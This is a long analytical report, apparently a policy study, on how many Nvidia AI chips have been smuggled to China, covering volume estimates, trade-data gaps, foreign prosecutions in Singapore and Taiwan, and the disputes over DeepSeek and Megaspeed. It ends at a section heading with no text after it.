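Counting only proven cases would give a lower bound, but a very low one. Epoch's list includes the Hao Global, Janford and ALX cases, which have each produced a guilty plea and together account for about 3,500 H100-equivalents. The whole list comes to about 282,000 because it also includes allegations that no court has tested. Epoch therefore says its total is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

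Two entries, the Super Micro case at 141,000 and the Singapore company Megaspeed at 111,000, make up almost 90 per cent of the list. Prosecutors say that most of the Super Micro servers went to China, but they give a firm figure for only about a fifth of them by value. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The gap of 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that any of the missing chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for anything from none of them to all of them.

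To get from the list to a total, Epoch discounts the allegations and then scales them up for the smuggling that nobody has noticed:

chips smuggled ≈ chips alleged × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

A rough version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all of the smaller cases, then takes off a fifth for inaccurate reporting. That leaves about 150,000. If investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000, fairly close to the 530,000 that Epoch gets from its full simulation. The total would be 1.5 million if they have detected a tenth, and 190,000 if they have detected 80 per cent.

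The detection rate matters most in the calculation, but there is little direct evidence for it. Epoch's central guess of about 25 per cent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch argues that detection should be easier for chips than for drugs, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but BIS has very little information on a buyer in Shenzhen compared with what tax inspectors have on file about the people they check.

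### Counting sellers in China

Selling controlled chips is not a crime in China, so sellers can advertise. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that a search of three Chinese websites found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual cards. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives roughly 100,000 chips on sale in December 2024.

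That figure is unreliable because only some sellers on one of the sites said how many they had in stock, several brokers may have been advertising the same servers, and some of the listings were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist use the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

Their main estimate is a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Most of it comes from multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. The calculation uses 38 to 150 sellers, based on a *Wall Street Journal* report of about 70, and 17 to 1,000 chips a month per seller. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips a year per seller, which gives 120,000 chips.

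The sales figure is the less certain of the two. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply an average of only about 200 chips a year per seller, which would make the total 15,000. They chose a higher figure because the same reports describe single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because a large, professional smuggler may never talk to a journalist. Both reasons are fair, but they make the estimate depend heavily on sellers about whom there is little evidence.

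Grunewald and Fist also modelled a second route, in which real cloud companies in Southeast Asia order tens of thousands of chips and send on a large share of them. They estimated only a 20 per cent chance that this route operated in 2024. If the allegations about Super Micro's servers are true, large front companies have since played a much bigger role than that estimate implied.

Interviews with smugglers provide better evidence of the size of deals. *Written Testimony*, which Allen gave to a House committee in 2025, cites interviews by The Information, a technology news site, with members of eight smuggling networks. Each network offered evidence of having completed deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price one of these smugglers charged for 2,400 H100s, the eight networks together would have sold at least 16,000 chips. Brokers have a reason to exaggerate, so contracts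 are better evidence than their claims.

A *Financial Times* investigation in July 2025, republished as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in three months. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Guilty pleas since the investigation have made Nvidia's long-standing claim that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" untenable.

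Epoch's count of sellers uses much of the CNAS method and gives a median of 700,000 through 2025. Epoch averages simulated results from this estimate and its estimate of 530,000 from known cases, which narrows the range. Several of the same reported deals appear in both estimates, so they are not independent enough to justify the narrower range. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

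The table uses Epoch's conversions into a single unit. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | Range in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| *Financial Times* | About April–July 2025 | 24,000 | 44,000 | None given |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
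| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS one and Epoch reused some of the CNAS assumptions. Epoch's 2025 figure is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

These methods also assume that chips on sale in China stay there. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

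### Tenders and customs records

Chinese universities and research institutes publish many of their purchase contracts, which sometimes name the chip. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that these institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts with suppliers that lacked the usual credentials. C4ADS also used trade records to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

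C4ADS's count of 56 chips is far below Epoch's estimate, but the two don't conflict. C4ADS counted only chips named in documents over about six months, and China's big AI companies don't have to publish their purchases. Contracts are much more useful for finding buyers than for estimating a total. But a contract doesn't prove when or how the chips entered China, and some older models could have arrived before the controls took effect.

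National trade statistics cover far more goods. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch study by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the mismatch well, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs about the goods or their destination but has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since importing the chips breaks US law, not Chinese law.

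If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would contain about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a bit more than a quarter of Epoch's total, which is plausible for one route. But importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a server made in Malaysia goes to China through a Singapore dealer, Malaysia can record an export to Singapore and China an import from Malaysia, even though both report honestly. Ordinary servers with no controlled chips could also account for some of the gap. CFR's *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, which examines a different gap in China's trade figures, makes the general point that comparing two sets of records can't separate the possible causes.

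### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18 per cent of the total, to Singapore. Many people mistook this figure for a sign of smuggling, because Singapore doesn't have enough data centres to use that many chips. Grunewald and Fist did too, describing the 18 per cent as exports to Singapore and suggesting that a reasonable share was bound for China. Their estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips doesn't depend on this figure.

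The figure is based on where Nvidia sent its bills, and large companies often handle invoices for a whole region from one office. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean minister, said that less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from goods physically delivered to the country, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). Based on that year's sales, this would be less than $1.3 billion.

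Later in 2025, Nvidia began sorting its revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated its figures for earlier years. The table compares the billing figures from Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)* with the recalculated figures from Nvidia's *Segment Information*.

| Year to January 2025, $ billion | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
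|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China and Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Both columns cover the same sales, but in the second, Singapore's figure falls to almost nothing and China's rises by almost $8 billion. That increase doesn't measure smuggling either, because a Chinese company could lawfully buy H20s or gaming chips through a foreign office, and neither column shows where any chip ended up.

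Nvidia billed $9 billion to Singapore in the quarter to April 2025. It reported that orders from US-based customers made up over 99 per cent of the revenue from controlled data-centre chips billed there. Even if the whole $9 billion had been for controlled chips, customers based elsewhere would have ordered less than $90 million of them.

This means the Singapore figure isn't evidence of smuggling, but the chips could still have reached China. Super Micro is a US-based customer, and prosecutors say a Southeast Asian buyer sent Super Micro's servers on to China.

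### Working back from the computing power used

Researchers could in principle measure how much computing power Chinese companies use and subtract everything they could have obtained lawfully:

smuggled = total used − lawful imports − Chinese-made chips − chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. But this total includes ChinaTalk's own estimate of smuggling, so the subtraction would be circular, as it was with Epoch's count of Huawei's processors. An independent total would avoid this problem, but it would have to be much more precise, because ChinaTalk's range is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than four times Epoch's central estimate of all smuggled chips.

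An AI model can sometimes provide a clue to the chips used to develop or run it. In November 2026 researchers reported "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Even if they are right, the developers could have rented the chips lawfully in a data centre abroad.

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) used published code to try to identify the chips used to train Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The training script used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a way of sharing memory that Nvidia restricts to data-centre chips. These features narrowed the candidates to a few data-centre models, but the researchers could not tell from the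 code which one Tencent had used. The difference matters legally because Tencent could lawfully buy an H20 at the time but not an H100.

Tencent's documentation had already said that it trained the model on H20s, which the rules allowed. Nobody made a false declaration or needed a licence, so there was no violation to prove, although the paper presents the case as evidence of how Chinese companies "evade and circumvent" the controls. The case is good evidence that clever software can get a strong model out of weaker chips, and so that the controls may achieve less than their supporters hope.

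The paper has better evidence elsewhere. Tencent said it had used A100s for an image model. Another paper, apparently from a team that had worked with Tencent, reported using eight H100s for a video-game model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the A100s could have come from stock bought before the controls began in October 2022. The H100s are more suspicious because Nvidia launched them later, in March 2023, but eight is few enough that the team could have rented them.

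### What the estimates can support

Even a very uncertain estimate can be good enough for setting a budget. Grunewald and Fist wanted Congress to raise BIS's annual budget from $191 million to $313 million, and calculated that civil penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase. Even if smugglers moved only 10,000 chips in 2024, the bottom of the CNAS range, BIS would need to impose and collect penalties on about a fifth of them. Collecting is hard when the smuggler is a shell company in Hong Kong. The administration has since requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

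Estimates can also help BIS write rules and choose targets. The Malaysian trade gap supports the November 2026 decision to require licences for Malaysia, though it provides no reason to include Brazil. BIS could follow up on the gap by asking Malaysia for the export declarations behind the shipments that China recorded as imports.

These estimates cannot establish that a named company broke the law. Grunewald and Fist say enforcement officials need the exporter's identity, the names of the people involved and the serial numbers of the chips to do that. Even if better data showed that smugglers diverted 60 per cent of the AI servers sent to Malaysia, a judge would almost certainly want evidence about a particular buyer's own shipment. The statistic alone would make it more likely than not that any given server had gone to China, which sounds like the civil standard of proof, but it would apply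 equally to an honest buyer in Johor whose servers were all still in their racks.

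## Investigations outside the United States

To prove that a particular server went to China, investigators usually need records from the countries it passed through. A server that goes to Malaysia through a Singapore company leaves records of customs declarations and bank transfers in both countries, and the people who arranged the deal may live in either. US agents have no power to seize these records, and local police can generally do so only when they suspect a breach of local law.

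Breaking US export rules is not in itself a crime in most of these places. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" but expects companies to take them into account, according to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published by its Ministry of Home Affairs. Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have instead charged people for allegedly lying to get the servers.

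### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, and prosecutors charged three men in February 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives the fullest account of the charges. It alleges that three senior staff of the Aperia group of companies, Alan Wei, Jenny Lim and Aaron Woon, conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. They allegedly told these suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, a company that police say he controlled, and that it would hold the servers and lease them out.

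The offence, fraud by false representation under section 424B of the Penal Code, carries up to 20 years in prison. Broadly, prosecutors have to prove that the statement was false, that the person making it knew it was or might be false, and that he acted dishonestly or fraudulently. They don't have to show that the servers contained controlled chips, needed a US licence or reached China. Days after the first charges, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone on to Malaysia but might have had another destination, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025).

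Singapore Law Watch reported that by March 2025 investigators had seized 42 phones and computers, asked banks for statements and begun interviewing witnesses. These sources should show what the defendants told the suppliers and what they planned at the time. Their intentions matter because a company that meant to keep its servers, but sold them a year later after losing a customer, did not lie when it bought them.

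The latest charges came on 13 November 2026, when prosecutors brought 41 against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If Aperia had told the suppliers it would use those servers itself, 41 sales to other companies would also be strong evidence that it never meant to, wherever the servers are now.

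Shi is accused of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, because the servers were allegedly proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Police say he had "reasonable grounds to believe" this. That standard is easier to prove than the willfulness required for a US export conviction. But prosecutors first have to prove Aperia's fraud, and a buyer might not know what Aperia had promised Dell.

Singapore has now charged five people and six companies. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reported that Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest every charge, and that their lawyers have asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time. Changing rules would be a better defence to a charge of breaking US controls than to one of lying about who would use the servers. The lawyers may do better to argue over what "end user" means, since a cloud company could reasonably call itself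 the end user of servers it rents out. Li would find that argument harder to make, because he allegedly said that the company would hold the servers and lease them.

### The Keelung indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the nine include one person from Nvidia and two former Super Micro employees. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56, which the exporters had declared as bound for Japan.

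Taiwan has its own export controls, but 何 (2026) reported in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* that exporting the Nvidia servers to China was not directly illegal in Taiwan. Stan reported that eight of the nine defendants are charged with breach of trust and document forgery. The ninth faces separate charges over money taken from a distributor, which is probably why Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counted only eight.

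To prove breach of trust, Taiwanese prosecutors must show that someone managing another party's affairs violated that duty, intending to make an unlawful gain or cause harm, and damaged that party's property or other interests. The obvious victims are Nvidia and Super Micro. A defence lawyer could argue that both were presumably paid for the servers and so lost nothing. Prosecutors could answer that the scheme exposed the companies to US penalties, but they may have to argue this in detail.

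The forgery charges look simpler. The defendants allegedly produced papers stating that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Nvidia requires staff to visit any customer that buys more than eight high-end AI servers, so the paperwork alone would not have been enough. *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026) reports that the group also set up a sham machine room. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager was a "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips.

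Taiwanese investigators had access to evidence that US agents would have struggled to get. They searched premises in three rounds and detained seven people. They can compare documents that place a server in a Taiwanese data centre with customs records showing that it left the country. They still have the 56 servers that customs stopped, and an expert can examine the chips and serial numbers. Prosecutors put the profit at more than $21.2 million, or about $290,000 for each server that reached China, which would help prove that the defendants acted for gain. But the man who ran the company approved to buy the servers is still wanted.

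### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began working with the police, customs and the communications regulator to investigate the servers in the Singapore case, according to The Vibes. No charges from that inquiry have become public.

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin from the country, or moving them through it, needs a permit. In principle, prosecutors could prove a violation of this rule much more directly than fraud, by comparing customs records with the ministry's list of permits. They would not need to know where the chips went after leaving Malaysia.

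The rule may be harder to use in practice. The ministry relied on a clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. The clause requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days before export if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods or use them for a "restricted activity". The Act defines that activity mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction, so a trader selling to an ordinary Chinese AI company might argue that the clause did not apply. A trader could also dispute that the chips are of "US origin", because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Adding the chips to the control list would resolve much of this uncertainty.

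The rule also came more than a year too late for the 27 servers in the Lui case.

### How these offences compare with US export crimes

| Place | Main offence | What prosecutors must prove | Whether they need the chips' destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Willfully exporting or reexporting without a licence | The item needed a licence and had none, and the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful | Usually, or at least the intended destination |
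| Singapore | Fraud by false representation | The defendant dishonestly gave a supplier false information | No, if the lie was about who would use or keep the servers |
| Taiwan | Breach of trust and document forgery | The defendant betrayed a duty to another party and harmed it, or made or used false papers | No |
| Malaysia | Moving AI chips without a permit | The chips fell under the rule and left, or passed through, without a permit | No, though the planned use may matter |

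A false statement is easier to prove than an unlawful export, but a court could find that Aperia lied to Dell without finding that any server went to China, or even that anyone broke a US rule. US prosecutors could still use the messages and bank records from such a case if the foreign government agrees to share them.

### Megaspeed and the limits of foreign help

Singapore's police needed American records for their inquiry into Megaspeed. They and Singapore Customs opened it in February 2025, as part of a wider inquiry into false declarations about server purchases. The ministry says companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. If a declaration named Malaysia as the destination and the servers stayed there, it was true.

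Police can get foreign evidence by asking their counterparts informally or through mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to use its legal powers. Such a request can, for example, obtain bank records in a form that a court will accept. These requests can take many months, and a government may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law or if helping would disrupt its own investigation. The two countries can also visit a site together, as BIS and Singaporean officers did at Megaspeed in June 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

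BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore says it first learned of the American interest on 24 June, the day of the visit. By then, the two governments' investigations had overlapped for about four months.

The ministry said the Singaporean police also sought information from Super Micro, which gave them "limited cooperation". The police raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and have asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September. By November 2026 they had received only limited information. Singapore had let Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, leave the country, so it has an interest in blaming Washington. But the ministry gave dates that US officials could contradict, and the joint statement issued five days later did not address the complaint. When the *Straits Times* asked about it, the Justice Department only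 pointed to its March announcement of the Super Micro arrests, and the FBI did not reply (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

The Justice Department may have held back evidence because it was building its own case against people at Super Micro, but this is a guess. The ministry doesn't say whether Singapore made formal requests, which would have been harder to ignore. The Singapore Police Force (2026) signed a cooperation agreement with the FBI in July, but the agreement covers online scams, cyber-enabled fraud and money laundering, so it may not help much with a server maker's sales records.

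Police had taken Huang's passport on the day of the visit. In February 2026 they concluded they had too little evidence to link her to the suspected false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed to them, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. She left the same day. Better American records might have strengthened the case against her or cleared her sooner. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

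Governments can bring suspects back through extradition, but this normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. For a suspect in Singapore, US prosecutors would probably have to describe the scheme as fraud, not just as an export violation. Extradition from Taiwan is harder still because the United States has no extradition treaty with it, though the two have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2002. EconoTimes reported that Steven Chang, the defendant still at large in the Super Micro case, lives in Taiwan.

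### China's objections and blocking rules

China rejects what it calls America's "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of US law to control dealings between companies in other countries. Singapore also declines to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. China weakened its own objection in October 2025 by announcing similar controls on some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended those controls a month later.

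Chinese law makes it hard for foreign investigators to get evidence from China. A 2018 law forbids people and organisations in the country to give evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval, and the Data Security Law of 2021 imposes a similar restriction on data stored there. US officials also need the Chinese government's consent for end-use checks. They can formally request evidence under a mutual legal assistance agreement signed in 2000, but the government has little reason to help prosecute people for supplying goods that Chinese law lets companies import. A Chinese buyer's refusal to answer questions from US officials is weak evidence of guilt, since answering could be illegal.

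China can also penalise companies for complying with US rules. Under blocking rules issued in January 2021, the Commerce Ministry can order people not to comply with a foreign law that it considers unjustified, and a Chinese company that loses money because someone complied anyway can sue for damages. The rules mainly target foreign laws that restrict Chinese companies' trade with third countries, so it is unclear how far they cover a direct sale of American chips. In May 2025 the ministry responded to BIS's guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors by warning that anyone who helped carry out the US measures might be violating a different law, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

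In 2026 Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions on some independent oil refineries. An export-control lawyer told Kharon that the instruction, though not about chips, would make Chinese distributors less willing to tell foreign suppliers who their customers were. A US exporter must still treat a refusal to identify customers as a red flag, but it is now less useful to investigators because even an honest distributor has a legal reason to refuse.

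## Official accusations and company denials

When the evidence is in China, or in files that officials don't want to disclose, the US government sometimes accuses a company publicly without taking it to court. No judge then tests the accusation, and the company can deny it without producing any records. US officials have been making such accusations against DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, since January 2025. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, was in a similar position until 8 December 2026, when prosecutors described its alleged role in an indictment, though they have still not charged it.

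### What officials said about DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and seemed remarkably cheap. According to the company's technical papers, it trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for China and could sell there without a licence until autumn 2023. DeepSeek later said in a *Nature* paper that it also owned some A100s. US officials and lawmakers said the company had many more chips than these.

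| Date | Who spoke | Allegation | Evidence released |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary | DeepSeek bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and got round the controls | None |
| April 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted" | A report that drew on outside estimates |
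| June 2025 | An unnamed senior State Department official, to Reuters | DeepSeek has "large volumes" of H100s and has tried to use shell companies and foreign data centres | None |
| February 2026 | An unnamed senior administration official, to Reuters | DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are probably in Inner Mongolia | None |

The committee's allegation refers to chips that are "currently" restricted, but Nvidia could sell H20s to China without a licence until April 2025, the month the committee published its report. DeepSeek could therefore have owned tens of thousands of restricted chips without anyone having broken a rule.

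The allegations also mix up conduct that the law treats differently:

- **Possession** is lawful if the chips reached China under a licence or before the controls covered them.
- **Remote rental** of chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre needed no specific licence until November 2026.
- **Smuggling** is a violation by whoever exported or resold the chips. DeepSeek would share the blame only if it helped to arrange the shipments or bought the chips knowing that they had been exported unlawfully.

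At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said that companies use smuggling, intermediaries and "remote access workarounds" to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He was right to distinguish evasion from violation, because some of the evasion was legal.

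The State Department official wouldn't tell Reuters whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100", though Nvidia can check only its own sales, not what a broker in Shenzhen resells. DeepSeek did not respond. Three other unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s bought after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had suggested.

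The Blackwell allegation is the most serious of the four. The US government had not allowed Nvidia to sell its top Blackwell chips to China, and if the chips were in Inner Mongolia, DeepSeek can't have been renting them abroad. But the official didn't specify which Blackwell product was involved, and Nvidia has also lawfully sold weaker gaming cards in China that use the Blackwell design. The official declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

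The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The prediction may be right, but it makes the allegation very hard to refute, because a model without traces of Nvidia hardware would fit the allegation as well as a model with them. Satellite images wouldn't help much either, because they can't show the make of chip inside a building. DeepSeek's account of its recent success with Huawei's Ascend chips doesn't settle the matter, because it describes running a model for users, not training one.

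Nvidia declined to comment on the Blackwell allegation. Two months earlier, it had called a similar press report "farfetched" but promised to pursue any tip. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips. The allegation is plausible, since Taiwanese prosecutors say dozens of servers with Blackwell-generation chips have reached China, but the public evidence that DeepSeek has any of them is a statement by an unnamed official.

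### The dated record on Megaspeed

The public record on Megaspeed is much better, because agencies have confirmed some of the dates and Nvidia executives have testified. Most of the dates below come from the joint statement by the US Departments of Justice and Commerce.

- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring turns up suspicious activity.
- **February 2025:** Super Micro stops selling to Megaspeed, by its own account.
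- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later takes the lead.
- **17 November 2026:** The two departments publicly confirm the investigation.
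- **1–3 December 2026:** Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Tim Teter, its general counsel, answer questions from Congress.
- **8 December 2026:** Prosecutors unseal the new indictment.

The US Commerce Department has investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and Nvidia says it has found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

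### What Nvidia knew

Jensen Huang's defence changed over three days. In his prepared statement for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, he said, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge", as Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and wanted to get to the bottom of it. The second statement is much harder to disprove because it is only about what he believed, rather than what Megaspeed did.

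Jensen Huang also told the senators he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was diverting them to China or planning to. Even if that is true, it may not clear Nvidia, because the EAR also counts awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. If Megaspeed turned out to have a Chinese parent, BIS could seek a civil penalty from the exporter without proving knowledge.

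Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. Its spokesperson stressed that the June 2025 block was voluntary and that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List at the time. The joint statement mentions no letter, which fits Nvidia's account. Gioino reports that Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every such letter since January 2025, which should show whether Nvidia received one about Megaspeed.

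Without a letter, Nvidia had no special duty to get a licence for Megaspeed, but it could still have known that diversion was likely. Nvidia learned from the May 2025 request for sales records that investigators were interested in this customer. The request was a weaker warning than a "red flag" letter, and it does not show what Nvidia knew when it made earlier sales.

Nvidia's customer files would be better evidence than the memory of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He could not tell the House committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), two Democratic senators put Megaspeed's purchases at more than $4.8 billion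 since June 2024. Nvidia should have extensive records on a customer that size. Super Micro stopped selling to Megaspeed four months before Nvidia did, and investigators will also want to know whether it told Nvidia why.

The date of Nvidia's block is also in dispute. Teter testified that he ordered it in October 2025, according to *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026) by Sharpe Research, a little-known outlet that read the 183-page transcript. Nvidia and the joint statement both give June. Nvidia may have paused sales in June and made the ban formal in October, but this is a guess. Nvidia's shipping records would show whether it shipped any chips between June and October, after agents had asked for the sales records and inspected the customer.

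Teter and Jensen Huang also disagree about when Huang heard of the block. Teter said he told Huang "right away", while Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). The conflict affects Huang's credibility as a witness but makes little difference to Nvidia's liability, because its general counsel's knowledge counts as the company's.

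### Whether officials held investigators back

The allegation that officials protected Nvidia comes mainly from a *New York Times* report that relied on unnamed sources. Stanciuc (2026) summarises it in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. In August 2025 Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official, Kessler told them to follow the rules strictly in handling the case. Some officials thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

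On this account, Nvidia tried to reach the investigators, but nobody ordered them to be lenient with Megaspeed. Two senior Democrats went a little further in a letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). The letter cites reports that Commerce suspended the investigation "following outreach from Nvidia", which suggests that the emails caused the pause, whereas the *Times*' sources attributed it to a request from prosecutors. Prosecutors often take over when they suspect a crime, and in this case they may have wanted to stop BIS agents from interviewing their witnesses.

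The Justice Department also brought the first Super Micro charges in March 2026, months before the affair became public, which counts against the idea that it acted only under pressure from the press. The timing of those charges doesn't explain why the Commerce Department was slow to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, since a listing requires only reasonable cause. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of blacklisting that "Commerce has the pen" and President Trump as saying of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it". The Commerce Department says it has enforced its rules aggressively. It may have held off to avoid alerting suspects, but it hasn't said so.

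Lawmakers asked Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whether chief executive Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). His answer is striking, but it isn't evidence that Jensen Huang wanted this. The emails between Teter, Kessler and the agents would be far more useful.

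### The December 2026 indictment

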